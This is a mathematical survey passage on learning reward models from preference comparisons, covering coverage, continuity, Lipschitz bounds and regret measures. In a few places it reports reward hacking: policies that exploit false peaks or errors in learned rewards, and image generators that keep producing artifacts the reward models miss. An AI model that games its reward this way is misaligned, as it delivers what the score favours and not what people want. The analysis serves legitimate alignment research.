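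Pukdee and colleagues also applied the linear measure to real preference data. They trained linear rewards on fixed embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons relabelled by a separate reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity degree | Test accuracy |
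|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused datasets have the lowest connectivity to the test data and the lowest accuracy, as the theory would suggest. But there are only four datasets, and connectivity and accuracy don't rank them in exactly the same order. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly better accuracy. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. The measure would be 1 if training and test pairs had exactly the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 against its own test set. Finite samples or differences between the two sets must have a large effect on the measure.

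A full neural network can represent many more rewards than a linear function of its embeddings, and enlarging the class of rewards can lower the connectivity degree but never raise it. If connectivity is poor for the linear class, it is therefore also poor for the network, but it may still be poor for the network when the linear class has good connectivity.

### Text that the reference policy never samples

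Formally, coverage is no problem for language models. The final layer uses a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each possible next token and divides by the total, so every token has a positive probability. With unrestricted sampling, the support therefore contains every token sequence up to the length limit, including nonsense.

Truncated sampling, however, sets some tokens' probabilities to zero. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. If a developer collects slates this way, the reference policy in the theorem is the truncated sampler, and the choices give no direct information about any response that contains a removed token.

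The responses lost to truncation can make up nearly all of the original distribution. Suppose truncation removes 5% of the probability at each of 200 steps. An unrestricted sample then avoids every removed token with probability $0.95^{200}$, or about one in 28,500. If the developer aligns the unrestricted model, almost everything it generates lies outside the support of the preference data. A KL penalty towards the unrestricted model does not prevent this, because that model gives the removed tokens positive probability. Many of these responses will differ from sampled ones by only a few words, and a reward network may score them sensibly, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

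Without truncation, the support is still far larger than any dataset. A 200-token response whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, so a real dataset will almost certainly not contain it. The theorem's population includes it because the population is unlimited in size, but with a real dataset, the response's reward has to come from generalisation.

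### Collecting comparisons from the tilted policy

Many developers collect preferences in rounds, using responses from the partly aligned model. In the procedure Kang studies, the first slate comes from the reference policy. After each choice, the learner refits the reward to all choices so far, tilts $\pi_0$ by the new reward, and draws the next slate independently from the tilted policy.

The tilt keeps the support of $\pi_0$. If $-B\le R(x,a)\le B$, then $\exp(\eta R(x,a))$ lies between $e^{-\eta B}$ and $e^{\eta B}$. The normalising number $Z_R(x)$ is the average of this exponential under $\pi_0$, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

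$$e^{-2\eta B}\ \le\ \frac{\pi_R(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=\frac{\exp(\eta R(x,a))}{Z_R(x)}\ \le\ e^{2\eta B}.$$

A slate contains $K$ independent draws, so its probability under the tilted policy is at least $e^{-2\eta BK}$ times its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence between true and fitted choice probabilities is never negative, so the same factor carries over to the excess loss:

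$$\text{excess loss on tilted slates}\ \ge\ e^{-2\eta BK}\times\text{excess loss on reference slates}.$$

If the left-hand side is zero, the excess loss on reference slates is also zero, so the recovery theorem applies. A perfect fit to choices between the tilted policy's responses therefore recovers the reward on the whole support of $\pi_0$.

The factor can be very small. With $\eta=1$, $B=2$ and $K=2$, it is $e^{-8}$, or about 1/2981. In the worst case, a slate of two poor responses appears in the new data about three thousand times less often than in data from the reference policy. For rewards between −5 and 5, the factor is about one in 485 million. Learned gaps can be that large, since the average margins in the four datasets above are around 10.

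Slates that pair a good response with a poor one lose less probability under tilting. Suppose the reference policy produces a response with reward 2 with probability 0.99 and one with reward −2 with probability 0.01. Both responses appear in one in 51 reference slates, but in only about one in 2,700 tilted slates when $\eta=1$.

These bounds hold in every round because Kang's procedure always tilts the original reference policy. If each round tilted the previous round's policy instead, the factors could multiply, and after five rounds with $\eta=1$ and $B=2$, a single response's probability could fall by a factor of $e^{20}$, even before accounting for the other responses in the slate.

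Sampling from the tilted policy also exposes overrated responses sooner than underrated ones, because it compares them more often. Suppose there are four responses with equal reference probabilities, and the fitted reward scores three of them equally. If it scores the fourth 4 points too high, then with $\eta=1$ about one slate in 10 pairs that response with one of the others, and people's choices soon reveal the error. If it scores the fourth 4 points too low, only about one slate in 83 does, so the error can go undetected for a long time.

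This helps to explain why online direct preference optimisation needs milder coverage conditions than the offline version, as shown in work that Shi and colleagues cite. A fixed dataset must already cover every response that the trained policy might come to favour, whereas an online procedure can collect comparisons for a response after the policy starts to favour it.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) names several of the conditions in use. Global-policy coverage limits how much more probable a response can be under any policy in the class than under the reference policy. Local KL-ball coverage applies such a limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. For policies tilted by a bounded reward, the inequality above already gives a limit. With $\eta=1$ and $B=2$, no response is more than 55 times as probable as it was under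 the reference policy.

The same paper sets a more modest goal for learning from pairs drawn independently from the reference policy. Given a new prompt, the learner should output a response that beats a fresh draw from that policy with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. It could do this without knowing most of the reward gaps. It would need to identify a response near the top of what the reference policy usually produces, but it wouldn't need to rank the rest.

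## Why continuity in the response matters

When both rewards are centred and the reference policy draws the slates independently, zero excess loss makes the fitted reward equal to the true one at almost every supported response. The expected loss is an average over slates, so it stays the same if the fitted reward changes on a set of responses with probability zero. Such a change, even at a single response, can alter which response ranks highest, so equality at almost every response is not quite enough for a developer who wants the top-ranked one.

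### A reward that is wrong at one response

Suppose the reference policy draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true reward is

$$R^\star(a)=\tfrac{1}{12}-(a-0.5)^2,$$

where the 1/12 makes the average zero. The best response is 0.5. Let the learned reward $R$ equal $R^\star$ everywhere except at $a=0.9$, where it is 10.

The probability that a slate contains exactly 0.9 is zero. The two rewards therefore give the same choice probabilities on almost every slate, so $R$ has zero excess loss and no number of comparisons would distinguish it from the true reward. $R$ is also bounded, and it is centred because a single point adds nothing to the average. But $R$ is highest at 0.9, and choosing 0.9 instead of 0.5 loses $0.4^2=0.16$ of true reward.

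The learned reward could even be 10 at every rational number between 0 and 1. The rationals are countable, so they have probability zero under the uniform distribution, yet they include every number in this range that a computer can store in floating point.

Such errors don't change the KL-tilted policy or, with probability one, the best of 16 responses sampled from the reference policy. They matter when a developer searches the whole support for the highest reward. Kang evaluates rewards by this kind of search, and therefore measures the distance between two rewards by their largest difference anywhere on the support. The usual alternative, the essential supremum, ignores sets of probability zero and would treat $R$ and $R^\star$ as identical.

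### Continuous functions that agree almost everywhere

Continuity rules out isolated errors. Kang's lemma applies to a probability distribution $\mu$ with support $S$ on a separable metric space. If two functions are continuous on $S$ and equal with probability one under $\mu$, they are equal at every point of $S$.

The proof first shows that the support $S$ has probability one. A separable metric space has a countable collection of open sets such that every neighbourhood of a point contains a member of the collection around that point. A point outside $S$ has a neighbourhood of probability zero, so it lies in a member of the collection that also has probability zero. These members cover everything outside $S$, and because there are only countably many of them, their union has probability zero.

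The rest of the argument is the same as the last step of the recovery proof. If the two functions differed at one supported point, then by continuity they would differ at every supported point nearby. Together, those points have positive probability, so the functions could not be equal with probability one.

In the example, the error at 0.9 is about 10.08. If the learned reward were continuous, its error would exceed 5 on an interval around 0.9. Some slates would contain responses from that interval, so the excess loss would be positive.

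The support is the right set for this conclusion because it depends only on the reference policy. Two rewards that agree almost everywhere agree on some set of probability one, but that set can change with the learned reward. The support can also include responses with zero density. For example, a policy with density $2a$ for $a$ between 0 and 1 has density zero at $a=0$, but 0 is in the support because every interval around it has positive probability.

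### Text and other discrete responses

For text, the continuity premise holds automatically, because any two different strings are at least one edit apart, so every function on strings is continuous. Each string in the support also has positive probability, so a centred reward that is wrong at even one of them has positive excess loss.

An error can still add very little to the loss. If a string has probability $10^{-87}$ and the reward model scores it too high by 10, the excess loss for pairs rises by roughly $10^{-86}$. The theorem rules out even this error because it assumes an excess loss of exactly zero, but no dataset could reveal such a small increase.

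Anything a computer stores is, strictly speaking, discrete. If the response is a digital image, for example, it has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many values. But there are so many possible images that it is more informative to treat pixel values as real numbers and ask how fast the reward can change between similar images.

### Where the premise does work

Continuity is a substantive assumption in robotics, where a response may be a joint angle or a motor command, and for images treated as lists of real numbers. The true reward can be discontinuous in such settings. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained networks to infer rewards for a simulated robot arm from flawed demonstrations. Their training labels were the true rewards of states rather than choices. In the pick-and-place task, the true reward includes a large, discontinuous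 bonus for success.

A continuous function must differ from a function with such a jump on a set of positive measure. If people's choices followed this reward, no continuous reward model would have zero excess loss, though a model could get ever closer to zero by making its slope at the jump steeper. If the model class allowed a jump at a known boundary, the lemma would apply separately on each side, leaving only the reward's values on the boundary undetermined.

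Schwarzer and colleagues report that fitting both the jump and precise rewards for grasping was difficult with the available data and model capacity. On the pick-and-place task, with their largest dataset and most misleading demonstrations, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.78 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. On a simpler reaching task, the scores were 0.93 and 0.96. The jump may not explain the larger gap on pick-and-place, because that task also requires more precision than reaching.

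If the reference policy generates texts of limited length, their embeddings are a finite set of points. When a developer searches freely among vectors for one with a high embedding-based reward, nearly all the vectors searched will lie between those points, outside the support.

Continuity does not determine the learned reward for responses outside the support. In the example, the learned reward could equal the true one from 0 to 1 and then rise with a slope of 10. It would be continuous and have zero excess loss, but at 1.1 it would be 0.83, while the true reward would be −0.28. The learned reward's maximum within the support is only 0.08. Schwarzer and colleagues observed failures of this kind when the labelled states did not cover every region a policy might explore. The inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

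Something similar may happen with images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that reward models for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt all fail to penalise structural artifacts, which image generators then keep producing. If the training comparisons included few such images, continuity would not have helped.

### How high a peak a small error allows

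When the excess loss is small but positive, continuity alone does not bound the largest error. If we replace the isolated error at 0.9 with a tent-shaped one that rises linearly to 10 and falls back to zero, over a distance $w$ on each side, the learned reward becomes continuous. The mean-square error is $200w/3$, which we can make as small as we like by shrinking $w$, but the peak error is still 10.

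What we need is a limit on how steep the error can be. A function $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz if $|h(a)-h(b)|\le L|a-b|$ for all $a$ and $b$. Suppose the error is $L$-Lipschitz and reaches a height of $M$ at an interior point $a_0$, at least $M/L$ away from both ends of the interval. Then for every $a$ within $M/L$ of $a_0$,

$$|h(a)|\ge M-L|a-a_0|.$$

A high peak therefore needs a wide base. Squaring and integrating over both sides gives

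$$\int_0^1 h(a)^2\,da\ \ge\ 2\int_0^{M/L}(M-Lt)^2\,dt=\frac{2M^3}{3L}.$$

The tent attains this bound exactly. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean-square error, the bound implies that an interior peak can be no higher than $(3L\varepsilon/2)^{1/3}$:

| Mean-square error | $L=1$ | $L=10$ | $L=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 2.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

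To halve the highest possible peak, either the mean-square error or the limit on steepness must be eight times smaller. The limit applies to the difference between the learned and true rewards, so a smooth model does not help if the true reward is steep.

In the example, a tent just over 0.16 high is enough to make 0.9 the top choice. With $L=1000$, its mean-square error is 0.0000027. For pairs, the excess loss is at most a quarter of the variance of the error, because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 1/4. The tent therefore adds less than 0.000001 to a loss of about 0.69, but the developer loses as much true reward as with the isolated error.

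The bound gets much weaker when responses have many dimensions, because a narrow peak then takes up a tiny share of the volume. For uniform sampling from a cube of side 1 in $m$ dimensions, the same calculation gives

$$\text{mean-square error}\ \ge\ \frac{2\alpha_m}{(m+1)(m+2)}\cdot\frac{M^{m+2}}{L^m},$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) proves a version with half this constant that also covers curved spaces. With $L=10$, a peak of height 1 requires a mean-square error of 0.067 in one dimension, 0.0004 in three and $4\times10^{-12}$ in ten.

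*Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations* (Nakano, 2026) uses a similar inequality to turn average errors into worst-case errors for equations from control theory. The inequality also covers peaks at the edges and corners of a box, where the box cuts off part of the peak's base. When the peak is narrow compared with the box, the bound on the worst-case error in $m$ dimensions is proportional to the mean-square error raised to the power $1/(m+2)$. To halve the bound in ten dimensions, the mean-square error must be 4,096 times smaller.

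Some results assume an unspecified limit on how quickly rewards can change. Schwarzer and colleagues assume equicontinuity, meaning that one such limit holds for all the rewards in the class. This lets them prove that the largest error, not just the average, goes to zero as the data grow. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, Kang's compactness assumption implies the same property for each prompt whose supported responses form a compact set. Neither assumption is enough to calculate how much data a developer needs.

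In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) consider a learner that must recover an unknown neural network from its exact outputs at chosen inputs, which is easier than learning from noisy choices. Guaranteeing a small error at every input can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension and the depth of the network, while the number needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with the dimension. For one class of seven-layer networks with 15 inputs, the guarantee would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This is a worst case over all networks in the class, and knowing more about the target could make the task easier. But a gap between average and largest error also appeared in a small experiment, where a network trained on 1,000 points of a one-dimensional function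 had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19.

### How steep neural reward models are

Neural networks with continuous activations are continuous functions of their numerical inputs, so they meet the theorem's premise. Kang's results on speed also require the class to be compact, and Kang proves compactness for linear and neural rewards. In the linear case, if no feature vector is longer than $M_\phi$, moving the weights a distance $\delta$ changes the centred reward by at most $2M_\phi\delta$ at any response.

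For neural networks, Kang also assumes that a small change in the parameters has a small effect on all responses at once. Bounded parameters and continuous activations do not guarantee this when responses are unbounded. An example is the network $\tanh(\theta a)$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and $a$ any real number. At $\theta=0$ it is zero everywhere, but for any positive $\theta$, however small, it approaches 1 as $a$ grows. If $a$ stays between $-r$ and $r$, the output is within $\theta r$ of zero, so a small $\theta$ has a small effect on all responses.

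These results do not establish how steep a trained reward model is. Most current reward models are transformers, which use self-attention to combine information from different tokens. Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but it has one over bounded inputs, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains. Token embeddings come from a finite vocabulary, so they are bounded. But finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that controlling the constant in a transformer usually requires changing the architecture.

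Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with 145 million parameters under such constraints. A model with a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the upper bound on the constant to $10^{264}$. With that bound, the one-dimensional formula allows a peak of about $10^{86}$ even when the mean-square error is 0.000001. The true constant may be far smaller, since the model's internal activations stayed well below the worst case, but this bound is too large to give a useful guarantee.

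Experiments on text show that reward models can react strongly to changes that should not matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the prompts and responses of an existing benchmark in 28 ways that preserve the meaning or at least the ranking. In one case, swapping the format of the final answers to maths problems reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for failures more aggressively, by finding the words that most affect the score and having a language model paraphrase them until the preference flips.

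These failures show that rewards can differ greatly between texts that people consider equivalent. They do not violate the theorem's premise, since every reward on text is continuous. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, which amounts to limiting how steeply the reward changes in some directions. On ordinary chat, this training cut the accuracy lost after the alterations from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on the original examples from 93.6% to 90.5%.

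*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for robots. Adding random noise to camera images lowered the best reward model's average score only gradually, from 0.83 to 0.81 and then 0.75. But random noise is a weak test of how steep the reward is. If a reward is roughly linear near an image with $m$ pixel values, a random change typically moves the reward about $1/\sqrt m$ as much as the worst change of the same size. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, $\sqrt m$ is about 390.

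A low Lipschitz constant is not always desirable either. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, and a reward that always gave similar scores to texts one edit apart would barely penalize the error. A useful Lipschitz bound for text needs a distance measure that puts paraphrases close together and right and wrong answers far apart.

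## Zero loss and zero regret

Developers usually want a learned reward so that they can pick a good response or train a good policy. Regret is the amount of true reward they lose by relying on the learned one. Temperature-zero regret depends only on the response that the learned reward ranks highest, while KL-regularised regret depends on the whole policy produced by tilting the reference policy by the learned reward.

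### Two definitions

For a prompt $x$, let $a_R(x)$ be the response in the support with the highest reward under $R$, and let $a^\star(x)$ be the supported response with the highest true reward. Kang defines the temperature-zero regret of $R$ as

$$G_0(R)=\mathbb E_x\big[R^\star(x,a^\star(x))-R^\star(x,a_R(x))\big].$$

Both terms use the true reward, and the learned reward affects regret only through the response it selects. The definition follows simple regret in bandit problems, where a learner experiments and is then judged only on its final choice. It suits a developer who uses a reward model to select one output and discards the rest.

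For policy training, write $J(\pi)$ for the KL-penalised objective under the true reward, averaged over prompts. The KL-tilted policy $\pi_{R^\star}$ maximises it. KL-regularised regret is what the developer loses by tilting with $R$ instead:

$$G_\eta(R)=J(\pi_{R^\star})-J(\pi_R)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_R\,\|\,\pi_{R^\star})\big].$$

The second equality follows from the algebra that gave the tilted policy. Only the KL term in the rewritten objective depends on the policy, so the rest cancels.

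A tilted policy is random by design, so it sometimes produces a worse response. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the best policy in an ordinary bandit problem can be deterministic, but with a KL penalty it must keep the support of the reference policy. This randomness does not itself add to KL-regularised regret, because $\pi_{R^\star}$ is random too.

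Suppose the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. A has the highest reward under both, so temperature-zero regret is 0. With $\eta=1$, the true-reward policy has probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the learned-reward policy has the last two swapped. The log ratio of the learned-reward policy's probability to the true-reward policy's is 0 at A, −1 at B and 1 at C. Its average under the learned-reward policy is the KL-regularised regret, $0.245-0.090=0.155$.

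When pairs are drawn independently, each pair of different responses has probability 2/9, counting both orders. The KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities is 0.083 for A and B, 0.067 for A and C, and 0.462 for B and C. Pairs that repeat a response add nothing, so the excess loss is $\frac29(0.083+0.067+0.462)=0.136$ nats. Most of it comes from B and C, the only pair that the learned reward ranks wrongly.

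The name "temperature-zero" comes from treating $1/\eta$ as a temperature. With finitely many responses and no tie for first place, KL-regularised regret approaches temperature-zero regret as $\eta$ grows. In the example, KL-regularised regret falls from 0.155 at $\eta=1$ to 0.007 at $\eta=5$. It also approaches zero as $\eta$ goes to zero, because both policies return to the reference policy. The excess loss is 0.136 for every $\eta$.

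### Which zeros imply which

Under the premises of the recovery theorem, if the excess loss is zero, the learned and true rewards are equal on the support for almost every prompt. Tilting the reference policy by either reward therefore gives the same policy, and any response that maximises one reward maximises the other, so both regrets are zero. This holds even if several responses tie, because they all earn the same true reward.

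Conversely, zero KL-regularised regret implies zero excess loss. If the regret is zero, then $\pi_R=\pi_{R^\star}$ for almost every prompt, so the rewards differ only by a prompt-wise shift. This shift changes neither the loss nor the tilted policy at any positive $\eta$. A reward that gives the right policy at one positive $\eta$ therefore does so at every positive $\eta$.

The example shows that zero regret at temperature zero implies neither of the others. This remains true even if we require a clear winner, since A leads the runner-up by 1 under both rewards.

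| If this is zero | Excess loss is zero | KL-regularised regret is zero | Temperature-zero regret is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL-regularised regret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature-zero regret | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

A learner can therefore settle on the right response while its policy is still improving. Kang uses this to explain why temperature-zero regret can fall much faster.

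### Different mistakes, different costs

When none of the three measures has to be zero, they can rank learned rewards differently. The table uses the same true rewards and uniform reference policy, with $\eta=1$.

| Learned rewards of A, B, C | Temperature-zero regret | KL-regularised regret | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.136 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.066 |
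| 1.5, 1.6, 0 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.040 |

Of the three wrong rewards, the last has the smallest excess loss but is the only one that selects the wrong response. It scores B just above A, so its predicted choice probabilities are only slightly off, but a developer who returns the highest-scoring response always gets B.

The rewards 4, 2 and 0 are in the right order, but the gaps between them are twice as large as they should be. Using them at $\eta=1$ is the same as using the true reward at $\eta=2$. The resulting policy earns more true reward than the optimal one, 1.85 against 1.58, but its KL divergence from the reference policy rises from 0.27 to 0.66, and this increase outweighs the gain in reward. A developer who tries several values of $\eta$ might correct this error without knowing about it. No positive $\eta$ corrects the rewards 2, 0 and 1, because they always make C more probable than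 B.

KL-regularised regret is also higher when a poor response is overrated than when it is underrated. Scoring C at 3 instead of 0 gives a regret of 0.996, because the policy then produces C two thirds of the time. Scoring C at −3 gives a regret of only 0.075, because C was already rare.

### Picking the best of several samples

Temperature-zero regret describes best-of-$N$ sampling well only when the number of samples, $N$, is large enough that the sample is likely to include the best supported response. With the learned rewards 2, 0 and 1 and $N=2$, the sample consists of B and C with probability 2/9, in which case the developer gets the worse of the two. The average loss is 0.22, although temperature-zero regret is zero. With $N=16$, the loss is about 0.0015, because few samples lack A.

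Temperature-zero regret can also be too strict. Suppose the reference policy produces one additional, terrible response with probability 0.0001, and the learned reward ranks it first. Temperature-zero regret is then large, but best-of-16 returns this response only 0.16% of the time. If a language model's support includes every string up to some length, the highest-scoring of these strings might never appear in any sample a developer could realistically draw.

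For moderate $N$, best-of-$N$ requires the reward to pick the best response in each sample, and a reward that ranks all supported responses correctly always does. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a reward is optimal for best-of-$N$, however badly it misjudges how much better one response is than another.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares best-of-$N$ with KL-penalised training by how each reweights responses. In KL-penalised training, tilting multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to the exponential of its reward. Best-of-$N$ multiplies it by a factor proportional to $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the response's reward quantile, the share of reference responses that score below it. Without ties, the full factor is $N U^{N-1}$. With $N=16$, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as probable,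 and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less probable. These factors are the same whether the two responses' rewards differ by 0.1 or by 10.

Benchmark results fit this distinction. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tests whether a reward model picks the one correct response out of four. Accuracy on this test correlates strongly with performance in best-of-$N$ sampling, but it is less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. One part of the benchmark uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A model that scored "red" far above "green" would have no temperature-zero regret, but a policy trained on it could learn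 to answer "red" almost every time.

### Better and worse responses outside the support

Both regrets compare only supported responses. Suppose the learned reward is exact on A, B and C, and add a response D that the reference policy never produces. If D has a true reward of 5, the excess loss and both regrets are still zero, but the developer who returns A gets a true reward 3 lower than D's. This could happen if truncated sampling removes a word that the best answer needs. Any policy that gives D positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, so training with the KL penalty cannot find D either, and the developer would need a different reference policy.

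Suppose D's true reward is −3 but its learned reward is 10. The excess loss and both regrets are still zero. If the developer drops the KL penalty and searches freely for the highest learned reward, the optimiser returns D, whose true reward is 5 lower than A's.

True reward can also fall while the policy stays within the support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* considers policies that maximise a learned reward within a KL budget. It builds on a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that true reward first grows roughly with the square root of the budget and then declines. A finite budget keeps the policy inside the support, so the decline must come from errors in the rewards of supported responses. Zero excess loss would rule out this decline, because the learned and true rewards would be the same and raising the budget never lowers the maximum learned reward.

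### The case for getting only the order right

If choosing a response is all that matters, asking for the exact reward may be asking for too much. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, propose order consistency as the goal instead. A learned reward $\hat R$ is order-consistent if, for any two prompt-response pairs with different true rewards,

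$$\big(\hat R(x_1,a_1)-\hat R(x_2,a_2)\big)\big(R^\star(x_1,a_1)-R^\star(x_2,a_2)\big)>0.$$

The learned reward is then a strictly increasing function of the true one. Order consistency implies zero regret at zero temperature, but the rewards 2, 0 and 1 are a counterexample to the converse. The definition also covers responses to different prompts. Best-of-$N$ doesn't need this, and choices within single prompts can't establish it, because shifting all the rewards for one prompt can change the order across prompts without affecting those choices.

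The argument compares reward modelling with classification. A classifier can be accurate even if its stated probabilities are overconfident, and accuracy may be the easier goal. Accuracy also depends less on the exact formula for how people choose. The only assumption is that people identify the better response more reliably as the gap in true reward grows, which holds for the Bradley-Terry model and for a similar model with normally distributed errors.

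They therefore propose a simpler training method, which labels each chosen response a win and each rejected one a loss, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one response at a time, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. In the running example, A, B and C beat an independent draw from the reference policy with probabilities 0.704, 0.5 and 0.296, counting a draw of the same response as half a win. A perfect classifier would therefore assign rewards of 0.87, 0 and −0.87. These are in the right order, so temperature-zero regret is zero. KL-regularised regret at $\eta=1$ is only 0.004, because the gaps between the rewards are just slightly too small.

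The formal guarantee for order consistency covers fewer cases than the argument. The guarantee in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of the paper, requires the learned order to agree with more than 85% of people's choices. In the running example, even the true order agrees with only 78% of choices between different responses. A learner with enough data could still find the true order, because the better response wins more than half the time in every pair.

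Some policy training methods also use the order of rewards rather than the size of the gaps between them. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-$N$ sampling. Its objective depends on rewards only through their quantiles, so any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the objective unchanged. *GOPO* (2026) uses ranks in the policy update, arguing that reward models often get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong. Policy training therefore needs accurate reward gaps only if its objective uses them, as the KL-penalised objective does.

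### When the size of the gaps matters

An objective that ignores the size of the gaps between rewards cannot make a bad response less likely when its reward falls but the ranking stays the same. With a uniform reference policy over three responses, best-of-2 returns A, B and C with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. If C's true reward falls from 0 to −100, the ranking doesn't change and best-of-2 still returns C one time in nine, so the average reward drops to −9.7. KL-tilting by the true reward at $\eta=1$ would almost never return C.

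The same problem arises when the outcome of a response is uncertain. Suppose the developer must choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the gamble is worth 1.2 on average and B is worth 1. Learned rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 put the outcomes in the right order but rank B above the gamble. Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless comparisons are therefore insufficient in such settings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences between gambles determine a utility up to a positive scale and a constant.

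Averaging across prompts raises a similar difficulty. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable. The paper proves that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always select the most preferred model from a limited set.

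This trade-off arises because all prompts share one network's weights, so improving some answers can make others worse. A developer who could choose the best response to each prompt separately would not face it. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

Under the multinomial-logit model, choice frequencies reveal reward gaps, and a reward with zero excess loss would have the correct gaps. Whitfill and Slocum object that these gaps may not measure importance. People would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements would have similar reward gaps. This objection applies even to a reward with zero regret of both kinds, because both regrets are measured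 in units of the reward that governs people's choices.

Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected these valuations from five labelers on more than 25,000 comparisons, and the labelers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the valuations predicted held-out valuations with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This test favours the first model, because it was trained on the quantity it had to predict. The labelers also never had to spend money.

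### How fast a reward teaches

Both regrets also leave out training time. KL-regularised regret evaluates the optimal policy for the learned reward, but policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model in small steps towards higher rewards, may stop far short of that policy. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward varies little among the responses the initial policy produces, the true reward rises slowly, no matter how accurately the learned reward ranks responses. Their lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

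To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They also made a version of the true reward that ranked responses in the same order but gave them closer scores. On a common scale, this version had a variance of 0.11 under the initial policy. A learned reward that ranked only 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly had a variance of 0.63, and training on it raised the true reward much faster than training on the version with the correct ranking.

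Although the true reward has zero regret by definition, the policy improved more slowly with it than with one of the learned rewards for the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and could reverse as the policy exploited errors in the learned rewards. A short training run may therefore produce a better policy with an inaccurate reward than with the true one.

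## When the loss is small but not zero

No developer reaches an excess loss of exactly zero, because datasets are finite and training stops early. Whether a small excess loss keeps regret small depends on how often the reference policy produces the responses that the reward model gets wrong and on how hard the developer optimises.

### A rare response with the wrong score

Suppose the reference policy writes a good response with probability 0.999 and a bad one with probability 0.001. The true reward of the bad response is 1 lower than that of the good one, but the learned reward is 1 higher. Two independently drawn responses include one of each with probability 0.002. On such a pair, the good response wins with probability 0.731 and the model predicts 0.269, which gives a KL divergence of 0.462. The excess loss is about 0.0009 nats above the minimum possible loss of 0.693.

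The learned reward ranks the bad response first, so temperature-zero regret is 1, as high as it can be with these two responses. The tilted policy does much better if $\eta$ is small:

| $\eta$ | How often the tilted policy picks the bad response | KL-regularised regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.003 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.23 |
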